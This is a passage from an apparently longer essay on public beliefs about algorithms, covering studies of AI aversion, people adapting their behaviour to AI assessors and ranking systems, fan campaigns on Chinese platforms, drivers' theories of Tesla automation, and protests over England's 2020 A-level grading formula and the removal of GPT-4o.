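*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants to test whether two beliefs could explain the conflicting findings on whether people prefer AI or humans. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personalisation. In all other cases, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. If one person rated AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time in the first case, and the human would get it about 64% of the time in the others.

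These two beliefs cover much of what the separate experiments found, including the expectation that a machine will overlook individual differences. But according to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study and how much personalisation the task needed. The analysis therefore shows that preferences followed the coders' ratings, which is weaker evidence than measuring each participant's beliefs.

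Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years. AI improved over the same period, so people may have been correcting their beliefs as the systems changed. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to AI with a physical body, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

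Whether people have to act on what they read also matters. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions. Participants in the loan experiment did mark the model down although they were only evaluating, but they had watched it make serious mistakes.

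*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found a modest average reduction, with an effect size of 0.23.

### When rejecting the algorithm may be reasonable

Calling a preference for humans a mistake assumes that the algorithm is better at the task. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that researchers also use "algorithm aversion" when nobody knows which is better, and even when humans are better. The preference may be a mistake in the first case, but it seems correct in the second.

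Lowens also objects that in most experiments, the human and the algorithm both just predict a number, whereas outside the laboratory, prediction is often only part of a person's job. Someone can fully understand how an algorithm works, accept that it predicts better, and still reasonably choose the human because the job involves more than prediction. Lowens calls this the task mismatch explanation.

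Lowens tested this idea with US judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Participants read about an algorithm that predicted far more accurately than judges whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, then said whether judges or the algorithm should decide. Lowens reports that a considerable portion of those who preferred judges were wary of a mismatch between what a judge does and what the algorithm could do. Doubts about accuracy cannot easily explain their choice, since they had just read that the algorithm was more accurate. But people may also give a respectable reason for a dislike they already had. Researchers can check this by describing an algorithm that covers more of the judge's work and seeing whether the objection weakens.

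The size of the mismatch depends on the law. Some bail laws require judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. Under these laws, a judge's job is mostly to predict, but an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would still leave out the risk of a new arrest.

Human discretion can also make decisions worse. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a study in which about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm and about 10% did better. The weaker judges reacted more to things that had nothing to do with the case. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious felony while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw later. The two groups of judges were similar in demographics, politics and experience,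 so a defendant who asks for a human judge could not easily tell which kind to expect.

People may also want a human to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Yalcin and colleagues cite research by Sela on software that settles disputes online. People thought the process was fair when the software acted as a mediator, but not when it imposed a decision as an arbitrator. Among other things, they valued the chance to give their own account. According to Dietvorst and Bartels (2021), people also want a human fund manager, rather than an algorithm, to make investment choices that have moral undertones.

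Antoniou's study separates aversion based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from aversion to using an algorithm at all. Evidence of accuracy can correct a false belief, but it can't show that a wish to be heard is mistaken. That wish can still cause harm, and the person harmed may not be the one who holds it. For example, a member of the public who prefers human judges loses nothing if a judge wrongly keeps a stranger in jail.

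Lowens argues that officials should therefore not dismiss public opposition to an algorithm as irrational. Officials who have never applied for food aid or gone through the immigration system may not know what a caseworker does besides apply the rules. Complaints from people with direct experience, such as students' objections to algorithmic exam grades, may be the only sign that the algorithm is leaving part of the job undone.

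## How people change their behaviour to suit the algorithm they imagine

Job applicants and Airbnb hosts cannot ignore the software that ranks them, so they usually adapt their behaviour to the criteria they think it uses. This changes the data the system receives, and sometimes the results make a mistaken theory look right.

### The loop between belief and behaviour

The loop begins when a person believes that a system rewards something and changes their behaviour to provide it. This changes the data the system receives. The system then produces a result, which the person treats as evidence about the original belief.

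Suppose a job applicant named Omar thinks screening software rewards confident language, so he rewrites his application to use more of it. If he gets an interview, he concludes the new wording worked. If he doesn't, he can conclude that he still didn't sound confident enough. He would learn more by sending the old version to half the employers, but someone who needs a job is unlikely to send an application he thinks is worse.

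People can correct a false belief if they sometimes act against it and compare the results, as Maya could have done by tossing a coin to choose when to post her videos. They are much less likely to correct it if they always follow it, or if, like Omar, they get a single verdict with no explanation.

The system can also change to fit the belief. If many applicants start writing confidently, and the employer trains new software to look for applications like those of the people it hired, the software may learn to favour confident wording. Omar's theory would then be true, partly because applicants had believed it.

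### Looking analytical for an AI assessor

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants on how people present themselves to an AI assessor. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On seven-point scales, those with the AI assessor described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed more strongly that their assessor prioritised analytical qualities (5.79 against 4.19).

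The effect also appeared when something real was at stake. To qualify for a pool of research participants, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes only slightly higher than those who expected a person. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to between 10, if all four came first, and 26, if all four came last. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm and 18 for those who expected a person.

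Goergen and colleagues then tried to change the belief. In an experiment with 2,321 people, some participants first wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and then presented themselves much as people did to a human assessor. In another, with 2,370 people, some read that it is a mistake to think algorithms cannot process emotions and intuition, and they presented themselves as even less analytical than people assessed by a human. The two experiments are good evidence that the belief causes the behaviour, although the second instruction also gave participants a strong hint about what to emphasise.

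The effect was weaker but still present when participants learned that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision. Their answers fell between those for an AI alone and those for a person alone. In a representative US sample, the effect was stronger among younger people and no longer clear from about age 62.

People also adjust their answers for human assessors. In a two-stage study that 1,138 people completed, the average analytical score was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. If the score without an assessor is closest to the truth, people exaggerated more than twice as much for the AI as for the human.

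A small average change can affect who gets a job, because some people adjust more than others. In this invented example, four applicants raise their scores by an average of 0.25 for an AI assessor, the same as the difference in the study.

| Applicant | Score with a human assessor | Score with an AI assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Ben | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Chloe | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Dev | 5.2 | 5.4 |

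An employer who hires the two highest scorers would choose Ana and Ben if a human assessed the candidates, but Chloe and Ana if an AI did. Chloe takes Ben's place because she has a stronger belief about what scores well with AI, or is more willing to act on it, although she is no more analytical than before. If all four had raised their scores by 0.25, the top two would still have been Ana and Ben, but an employer who accepted everyone above 6 would have taken Ben as well as Ana.

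Goergen and colleagues calculated that, with a cut-off of 6, 27% of participants would have passed only with the AI assessor. Some of them would probably have passed once and failed once even with the same assessor both times, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. Comparing the 27% with the share who would have failed only with the AI assessor would show how much of it came from the change of assessor.

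Whether the belief is right depends on the software. One employer's program may reward analytical answers, while another may reward warmth because the job involves caring for people. Goergen and colleagues warn that the belief may be inaccurate, since AI is getting better at interpreting emotions. An applicant who hides her intuition from a program that rewards it hurts her chances, and she won't learn this from a rejection without an explanation.

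The experiments measured how people described themselves to an assessor, and people can describe themselves as analytical without becoming so. De Bellis went further than these results in the University of St.Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, saying "We become what we believe AI wants to see".

### Living up to a wrong score

Omar and Chloe try to influence a score before they get it. A score can also influence people afterwards, even when they have nothing to gain from matching it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied this with 566 people who played the borrower in an investment game. An investor has 10 units, each worth 10 US cents, and can keep them or hand them over. If the investor hands them over, the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing.

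Borrowers in four of the five conditions learned that there was a prediction about whether they would return more than 10 units, enough to give the investor a profit. The prediction came either from a machine-learning model or from a rule based on human experts' judgments, and the investor either had or had not seen it. The fifth condition had no prediction. Before finding out their prediction, borrowers decided how much they would return if it was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable.

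| Condition | Average return after a favourable prediction | Average return after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, investor had seen it | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm, investor had not seen it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts, investor had seen it | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts, investor had not seen it | 13.58 | 10.74 |
| No prediction | 12.15 | 12.15 |

Investors who handed over their 10 units without a prediction made a profit on average. Those who had seen the algorithm's unfavourable prediction and invested anyway got back less than 10 units on average, as the algorithm had predicted.

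Bauer and Gill also compared the predictions with borrowers' answers to a survey question about returning favours. The effect came mainly from predictions that contradicted those answers. People who seemed inclined to repay returned 9.49 units after an unfavourable prediction from the algorithm, compared with 13.73 among similar people who got no prediction. People who seemed inclined to keep the money returned 12.46 units after a favourable prediction, compared with 9.41 without one. Predictions that matched people's inclinations made no significant difference. The survey question is a rough guide to those inclinations, since among borrowers without a prediction it correctly identified who would return more than 10 units only 63% of the time.

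Part of the explanation may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or standard one is given. An unfavourable prediction suggests a low standard, even if the investor never saw it. Borrowers who knew the investor had seen it may also have used that as an excuse, telling themselves that anyone who invested after such a warning did not expect much back. Borrowers without a prediction thought the investor expected 12.56 units, while those whose investor had invested despite the algorithm's warning thought the figure was only 5.79.

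Borrowers thought investors who ignored the human experts' warning expected almost as little, 6.37 units, yet these borrowers returned about as much as those without a prediction. Borrowers considered the experts and the algorithm about equally accurate, but they thought investors trusted the experts more, when investors actually expected almost the same accuracy from both. Bauer and Gill suggest that investing against the experts' advice therefore seemed kinder to borrowers and more deserving of a reward. They say their evidence supports these explanations but does not rule out others.

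Disclosing the model's predictions made it look more accurate than it was, because people's behaviour moved closer to what it predicted. A common measure of accuracy is how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who repays than to one who does not, where guessing would achieve 50%. The same model scored 56.7% when borrowers knew nothing of its predictions and 60.3% when both sides knew about them.

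Telling people their scores could do more harm if a company retrained its model on the results. Suppose 70 out of 100 borrowers would repay a loan, but a model marks all 100 as bad risks. A lender gives them loans anyway and tells them their scores, and 20 of the 70 then fall behind. The lender's records now show 50 failures instead of 30, and a model trained on those records will rate similar people as riskier than they are. The lender could detect the problem by withholding scores from a randomly chosen group and comparing how the two groups repay. If it refuses loans to everyone with a low score, it will never find out that most of them would have repaid.

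The effect may be weaker outside the experiment. People who default on a real loan can face a court case and find it harder to borrow again, while these participants risked nothing by keeping a few dollars. They played only once, got no explanation of how the model had reached its prediction, and could not challenge it. They also had to decide what to do under both predictions, which may have drawn their attention to the difference between the two. The largest drop occurs when an investor ignores an unfavourable prediction, which happened in only 15.4% of cases in a trial with 25 investors.

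### Hosts, drivers and couriers

People who work through a platform see results every day, so they should have more chances than a job applicant to correct their theories about its algorithm. In 2018, Shagun Jhaver and two Airbnb researchers, Yoni Karpfen and Judd Antin, published interviews with 15 Airbnb hosts. They argued that hosts face a "double negotiation", because they have to appeal both to guests and to an algorithm they only partly understand. Some hosts were anxious because they were uncertain about the algorithm and felt they could not control it.

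The Airbnb hosts worried mainly about where their homes appeared in search results. Some repainted walls, replaced furniture or took better photos, which would probably attract guests even if it didn't affect their ranking. Others logged on many times a day or kept updating their calendars because they suspected that activity improved their ranking. A few wrongly marked their homes as safe for children in the hope of moving up. Airbnb could not confirm that this helped, and the false labels mislead families who rely on them.

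A host can easily find false support for these theories. Bookings vary with the season, local events and competitors' prices, so a host who starts logging on hourly in May may attribute the summer rise in bookings to the effect of logging on. Airbnb could test far better whether logging on often raises a listing's ranking, by comparing similar homes whose hosts log on more and less often. Even that comparison could mislead, because hosts with more bookings may log on more often to manage them.

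*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* mentions research by Yu and colleagues on delivery workers who set up private social media groups, where they worked out theories of the algorithm and shared ways of resisting it. But even a large group can misread what its members see. Suppose a ride-hailing driver believes that the app rewards drivers who turn down badly paid trips. She turns down 20, and 12 times a better offer arrives within ten minutes. She doesn't know how many better offers would have come up if she had accepted those trips, because the app might not have shown them to her while she was driving.

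Rosa could use the same coin toss before each shift to decide whether to accept every trip or turn down the cheap ones, then compare her hourly earnings. That would show whether turning trips down pays, but not whether her theory is right. She might earn more because she was free when a better trip came up, even if her refusals had no effect on which trips the app offered her. The difference hardly matters to her income until the company changes the app, and then she needs to know which explanation was true.

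Checking a theory about how an app sets pay or distributes work requires records of the offers made to many workers, including the ones they refused. Interviews and group chats cannot replace those records.

### Fans who act together

Fans of pop stars are numerous enough to run large tests, and sometimes to change a platform's results on their own. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* draws on two years of research, from 2021 to 2023, with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs. Two of the researchers joined in the clubs' work, spending one or two hours every weekday on tasks such as liking and reposting. They sometimes gave advice that organisers used in their plans, so they influenced some of what they were studying.

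The organisers believe that brands and television producers look at social media metrics when they choose celebrities, so they treat liking and commenting as work for the star's career. They call their research "decoding" the algorithm. They collect tutorials from other fan clubs, test the advice, adapt it to their own members and publish new instructions. They estimate that about 10% of a club's followers join in everyday tasks, 3% to 5% take on complicated ones, and up to 20% help with a major event such as an album release.

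| Theory | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Liking and reposting the top post under a topic helps the topic trend on Weibo, a Chinese social media site | A tip from a fan who worked for Weibo's parent company, and one topic that trended after fans followed it |
| Long chains of replies raise a comment's position on Weibo, but only if the people replying are paying members who often interact with the account | Organisers' experience that other people's replies can look like the work of bots and push the comment down |
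| A video needs 100,000 plays in 24 hours to reach the trending list on Bilibili, a Chinese video site | Some videos got there with fewer plays, and others had more and did not |
| Bilibili counts only a few plays per person per day | Bilibili's own published explanation |

Fans can easily mistake a success for proof, as the first theory shows. After the topic had trended for about two hours, the organiser told her followers, "The new tutorial is so useful!" She considered the campaign a test, but any organised campaign might have made the topic trend, whichever posts the fans had liked. A fairer test would use the same number of fans on each of several similar topics and tell them to concentrate on the top post in only half of the topics.

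The Bilibili rumour was easier to refute because it specified an exact threshold. Fans noticed exceptions and knew that the rule was wrong, or at least incomplete, but they still did not know what to do instead. One frustrated organiser said that fans could only work "blindly and keep experimenting". When people do not know how much effort is enough, they can always take a failed campaign as a reason to try harder next time.

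Clubs can share a theory and still act differently. Organisers for Chinese celebrities, whose followings are huge and unruly, told all fans to avoid long chains of replies. Clubs for Korean stars were smaller and easier to coordinate, so they let only qualifying members post them. On YouTube, one organiser believed the site counts no more than about five views of a video per day from a logged-in user. Chinese fans often watched more than that, so they logged out. International fans usually watched three to five times and stayed logged in so that each view counted.

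The best evidence that some of these tactics work comes from the platforms' attempts to stop them. In December 2020, Weibo set up a separate trending list for entertainment after fans repeatedly pushed their idols onto the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise songs in its charts. Melon would have had little reason to exclude these plays if they had made no difference. Even a correct theory can go out of date, because a platform has a reason to change a rule once enough fans exploit it.

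### Drivers of partly automated cars

Wrong theories can be more dangerous when the algorithm controls a car than when it compiles a trending list. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers, 12 of whom had Teslas. Their cars could steer and control their own speed, but the drivers had to be ready to take over at any moment, so they needed some idea of when the car was likely to fail.

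Most of the drivers' theories were about what the car could "see". One driver thought it stopped in busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another thought it struggled on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it had too little to sense. A third noticed that the car tried to stop at the top of a hill and concluded that it could not see the road on the other side.

Such theories affected when people trusted the car. One man avoided using the automation in crowded tourist areas. Another joked that on a highway he could "sing and dance and eat dinner", as long as he held the wheel and watched the road. One driver grabbed the wheel at a construction site when he saw lane markings run underneath a concrete barrier, and he advised others to take control whenever they saw this. His advice is sound even if he was wrong about exactly how the car uses the markings, because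 taking over there does no harm.

Other theories were less reliable guides. One driver said that his car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". Another had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes, and he thought that size mattered. The deer contradicts the cone theory, unless the two cars had different software, and the large boxes are hard to explain if size is what matters. Each driver generalised from a few incidents, and neither knew what the other had seen.

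Drivers found sudden braking for no visible reason the hardest thing to explain. One woman suspected the shadows of overpasses, and a man wondered whether an optical illusion was affecting the camera. If the shadows are the cause, the woman can be ready to press the accelerator before each overpass, but otherwise she may relax between overpasses, where the car is just as likely to brake in front of traffic.

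Drivers also formed theories about how to teach the system. One repeatedly pressed a button that sent the manufacturer a recording of his car struggling on the gravel road to his home. After an update, the car handled the road better, and he thought his reports had helped. They may have, but the manufacturer could have been improving the car's handling of gravel for everyone anyway. He could not find out, because the company did not tell him what it did with the recordings.

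Perry and Ammari warn that inaccurate theories could lead people to trust the car too much or to intervene in the wrong way. Their interviews show that theories guide how people drive, but Perry and Ammari did not measure whether drivers with less accurate theories have more accidents. Most participants were men, and all were recalling events they may have misremembered.

Excessive caution and excessive trust are both hard to correct. A driver who always takes over in heavy rain will never learn whether the car could have handled the rain, though this does little harm. Someone who trusts the car too much will learn of the mistake only when something goes wrong, which may take a long time. If a car mishandles a certain bend once in every 500 trips, a driver who goes through it 250 times a year has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure all year, and could reasonably come to believe that the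 car handles the bend well.

If 1,000 people drove such cars through the bend equally often, they would have about 500 failures a year between them. The manufacturer could see the pattern in its records, but none of the people Perry and Ammari interviewed knew whether other drivers had the same problems in the same places. Perry and Ammari recommend that manufacturers show drivers these patterns, so that someone approaching the bend would know what had happened to other drivers there.

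## Protest and blame

Unlike Airbnb hosts, pop fans and drivers, the 18-year-olds who received A-level grades in England in August 2020 could not change their behaviour to get a better result, because their schoolwork was already over. A-level exams decide most English university places, but the government had cancelled them because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had told exam boards to calculate grades instead. On 13 August, nearly four in ten grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils protested in the streets, some chanting "fuck the algorithm", and on 17 August the government abandoned the calculated grades.

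Ofqual published its method on results day, so anyone can compare what the protesters said with how the grades were calculated, which is rarely possible with a social media feed.

### How Ofqual calculated the grades

For every subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. The method in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) relied on the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades, except in small classes. For each grade, it first worked out what percentage of a class should get that grade or better:

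P = c + r × (q − p)

The starting point, c, is the percentage of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years. The rest of the formula adjusts for whether this year's pupils did better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. The exam boards predicted results for the school's past pupils (p) and this year's (q) from national records of how often pupils with similar GCSE results got each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of pupils in the top tenth by GCSE results got at least an A, compared with 6.7% in the fifth tenth. The adjustment shrinks when GCSE records are missing, because r is the share of past pupils or of current pupils who have them, whichever is lower.

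Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking a subject this year and had 20 in each of the last three years. This year's pupils have better GCSE results than the earlier pupils, and 16 of the 20 have usable records, so r is 0.8. For grade A, the calculation is 20% + 0.8 × (32% − 22%) = 28%.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Prediction for past pupils (p) | Prediction for this year (q) | Share this year (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
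|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 6% | 11% | 9% | 1.8, rounded to 2 |
| A | 20% | 22% | 32% | 28% | 5.6, rounded to 6 |
| B | 45% | 44% | 54% | 53% | 10.6, rounded to 11 |
| C | 75% | 70% | 80% | 83% | 16.6, rounded to 17 |
| D | 90% | 88% | 93% | 94% | 18.8, rounded to 19 |
| E | 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 97% | 19.4, rounded to 19 |

The teachers' ranking then settles who gets which grade.

| Place in the ranking | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
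|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A* | A* |
| 3 | A* | A |
| 4–6 | A | A |
| 7–8 | A | B |
| 9–11 | B | B |
| 12–14 | B | C |
| 15–17 | C | C |
| 18–19 | C | D |
| 20 | D | U (ungraded) |

Eight pupils lose one grade, one loses two, and 11 keep the grade their teachers chose. The teachers expected everyone to pass. But 3 of the 60 earlier pupils had failed, so the formula predicts that 0.6 of a pupil will fail this year, which rounds up to one. If the teachers had given all 20 pupils an A*, the calculated grades would have been the same.

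A pupil's own GCSE results affected only the prediction for the class and did not decide the pupil's grade. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had an A* in the subject could get one only if the class had better GCSEs than earlier classes. In a class of 20, the predicted share of A* grades would have to reach 2.5%, which is half a pupil.

Finally, the exam boards placed all pupils on an artificial scale with 100 marks for each grade, then moved the grade boundaries for the whole country to make the results in each subject fit a national prediction. In the example, the pupils in 6th, 11th and 17th place would be less than three marks above a boundary, so they would be among the first to drop a grade if the boundaries rose.

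### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a handful of pupils, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size with an average (the harmonic mean) that stays low if either the current class or the past group is small:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ pupils this year + 0.5 ÷ pupils in past years)

A class of 20 pupils with 60 past pupils would have a calculated size of 30. If the size was above 15, only the formula counted. If it was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. In between, the exam boards mixed the two. A class of 6 with 12 past pupils would have a size of 8, so the teachers' grades would have a weight of 70%.

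Ofqual expected teachers to grade generously and knew this exception would help pupils in small classes. It could have offset this nationally by lowering grades in large classes, but decided to let overall results rise instead.

### The results and the accuracy tests

Ofqual reported that 58.7% of 718,276 A-level grades matched the teachers' grade, 35.6% were one grade lower, 3.3% two lower and 0.2% at least three lower. About 2.2% were one grade higher. The calculated share of entries with an A or A* was 27.6%, below the 37.7% teachers had proposed but above the 25.2% awarded in 2019.

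Ofqual had tested the method by using it to predict 2019 grades. It got 68% of history grades exactly right, 65% in biology, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. It was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

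That comparison makes the method look more accurate than it was, because the test assumed that each school had ranked its pupils correctly. Real teachers had to rank them without an exam, sometimes across several teaching groups. But exam grades are only about 75% reliable, according to Sherwood (2021) in "An A*, in Reputation Management?", so some of the mismatches may have come from errors in the grading. A wrong prediction could also be too high. Nobody could run a similar test on the teachers' grades, because teachers had never produced such grades before.

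The protests spread quickly. *'Fuck the Algorithm'* (Meadway, 2020) credits them and a national outcry with forcing governments to back down, first in Scotland and then in Wales, England and Northern Ireland. England reversed course on 17 August. Pupils then received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

### What protesters said and what the calculation did

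*The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) quotes tweets that make many of the protesters' claims. The table compares some of these claims, and the general complaint about schools' past results, with Ofqual's figures.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grades depended on how earlier pupils at the school had done | Correct | Past results were the starting point for every class that was not small |
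| The algorithm could not deal with small groups | Correct | Ofqual agreed and used teachers' grades for them |
| It failed pupils | Correct | 1.8% of calculated grades were fails, against 0.3% of teachers' grades |
| Private schools did better out of it | Roughly correct | They gained most at the top grades, though no rule mentioned the type of school |
| An algorithm would fully decide 97% of GCSE results | Roughly correct | Ofqual's modelling implies about 95%, but teachers' rankings still mattered |
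| It downgraded a quarter of state pupils and a tenth of private pupils | Wrong | Both figures cannot be right if 39% of all grades went down |
| It was racist | Wrong, if this means that ethnic gaps grew | The share of A and A* grades rose by 1.3 points for Black pupils and 0.8 for white pupils |

From 2019 to 2020, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain much of the difference, because teachers' grades were allowed to stand in them. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough for this, compared with 9% in mathematics. But private schools also started with many more top grades, so their proportional rise was about 11%, close to the 10% at comprehensives. At the colleges it was 1%. The colleges, which often have large classes, had more reason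 to complain than the comprehensives.

Whether the method hurt poorer pupils depends on what its grades are compared with. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) divides pupils into three groups by family background, estimated from where they lived ("CAG" was the official name for a teacher's grade). Relative to teachers' grades, the share of pupils with at least a C fell by 10.4 percentage points in the poorest group and 8.3 in the richest. The share with an A or A* fell slightly more in the richest group (11.4 points) than in the poorest (10.4). But compared with the 2019 results, the gap between rich and poor narrowed a little at both levels. Ofqual warned against firm conclusions, partly because teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils more. The figures also leave out pupils with no record of where they lived, probably including many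 at private schools.

Ofqual mostly checked for bias by comparing 2020 with earlier years. A method that reproduces old inequalities will pass that test. Group averages also cannot show what happened to a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results. Freeguard, in *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*, names these pupils, along with those at fast-improving schools, as the ones who suffered most. As the formula shows, they were right to complain that the method did not judge them as individuals.

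### Blaming the algorithm

Heaton and colleagues studied whom people held responsible, using 18,239 English-language tweets posted from the UK between 12 August and 3 September 2020. They used software to find unusually common words, then read the sentences around "algorithm", "Ofqual", "government" and "students" to see who was described as doing what to whom.

Early on, people often wrote as if the algorithm had acted by itself, saying that it had "caused today's chaos" and was "ruining lives". Later, they more often presented Ofqual and the government as responsible. People also described them as the algorithm's owners, in phrases such as "the government's algorithm". They hardly ever presented students as responsible. Heaton and colleagues argue that this variety of wording makes it unclear who is to blame. For example, "the algorithm used for a-level grades" leaves out who used it.

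The study cannot show how many people blamed the algorithm rather than the government, because every search term contained the word "algorithm" and so missed tweets that criticised a minister without using it. A tweet saying that the algorithm did something is also weak evidence that its writer blamed the algorithm. People say that a storm destroyed a house without holding the storm morally responsible, and "the algorithm" may often have been shorthand for the whole policy. In *#FuckTheAlgorithm*, Benjamin (2022) extends Bucher's idea of the algorithmic imaginary to the protesters' chant and interprets the chant as a way of confronting power. People can chant it without believing that the software acted alone.

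Prime Minister Boris Johnson made the best-known attempt to blame the algorithm when he told pupils on 26 August that a "mutant algorithm" had affected their results. In the collection's most popular tweet that day, a user asked who had set the algorithm's parameters and answered "ministers!"

Freeguard calls blaming the algorithm "too easy and completely wrong", because people chose the rules and the data, and the Royal Statistical Society and a parliamentary committee had warned them of the problems. The education secretary had said in March that grades should follow a similar pattern to other years, but teachers then proposed about one and a half times the 2019 share of A and A* grades. Ofqual would have had to cut about a third of those top grades whether it used a formula or a panel of experienced headteachers. The formula determined which pupils lost out, but the decision to prevent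 a large rise in grades made most of the losses unavoidable.

There was a serious argument for that decision. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day, and some schools were more generous than others. Without a correction, a pupil with a cautious teacher could lose a university place to an equally good pupil whose teacher was generous.

Ofqual and the government later disagreed about who had chosen the method. According to Sherwood, Ofqual's former chair, Roger Taylor, wrote in 2021 that it had recommended either socially distanced exams or leaving certificates, and that the government had rejected both. Sherwood compared this account with an Ofqual paper from 16 March 2020, which considered 11 options. The shortlist of three included adjusting teachers' estimates to fit previous years' results, while leaving certificates were among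 the eight options discarded. The paper shows that Ofqual preferred exams but was willing to use such a method. It does not show who first suggested it. In July 2020, the parliamentary education committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately, but Ofqual refused, so people who wanted to object to the design before it affected anyone had little information about it.

Huy Duong, the father of an A-level student, used a slide from an Ofqual presentation on 21 July to correctly estimate that nearly 40% of grades would fall below the teachers' proposals. The *Guardian* reported his estimate on 7 August, six days before the results.

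### A revolt against a change that had not happened

In the A-level case people protested after the harm, but in February 2016 Twitter users protested against a change they only expected. BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon order tweets by algorithm instead of showing the newest first, and users responded with the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz analysed 102,827 of these tweets in *"Algorithms ruin everything"* (2017) and found that most of the resistance came from violated expectations, because the change did not fit what users thought Twitter was. People with more detailed theories of the algorithm made more specific complaints.

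The change that Twitter introduced a few days later was milder than many had feared. It put a selection of tweets at the top, kept the rest in chronological order below, and let users turn the feature off. The protest was therefore based on a forecast that was at least exaggerated. But users were right about the company's direction, and by 2023 Twitter was opening on an algorithmic feed.

A false belief is more likely to have enlarged the protest in this case than in any other in this section. An accurate description of the new feature might have kept many people from joining. But we cannot tell from the tweets how many, because everyone in the collection had already joined, and some would have objected to any ranking.

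### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had about 5,000 doses in its first round of Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, were chosen to receive them, although many were treating Covid patients. They protested at the hospital, and leaders apologised and blamed an algorithm that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on for weeks.

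MIT Technology Review obtained the formula and published it a few days later. It was a simple set of rules that added points for a person's age, how common Covid was among staff in the same job or department, and categories in the state's guidelines. It gave extra points to people over 65 or under 25, which helped few residents. Residents also moved between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter in the calculation. The formula gave no points for treating Covid patients.

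Someone with a pencil could have calculated the scores and noticed the omission, but the organisation had not shown staff the rules. By blaming "the algorithm", leaders made it sound as if a complicated machine had malfunctioned, when people had written a short list of priorities and left out an important one. The residents didn't need a theory of the formula to know that colleagues who worked from home were ahead of them.

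### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older model GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu without advance notice. Many users had built their work around GPT-4o or treated it as a companion, and they campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Users had several theories about what had changed, and they were not equally good:

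- **GPT-5 was less capable.** This was partly right on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the system for choosing between models had broken, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". The fault was temporary, and it said little about the model itself.
- **OpenAI was secretly swapping models.** In September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. OpenAI confirmed that it was sending some sensitive and emotional conversations elsewhere.
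- **The purpose was to save money.** OpenAI said the purpose of the switching was safety. Both motives could have played a part, and outsiders had no way to tell.

The second theory is like a suspicion of shadowbanning that turned out to be true. Users noticed that replies differed from what they were used to, and the only organisation that could confirm their suspicion did so.

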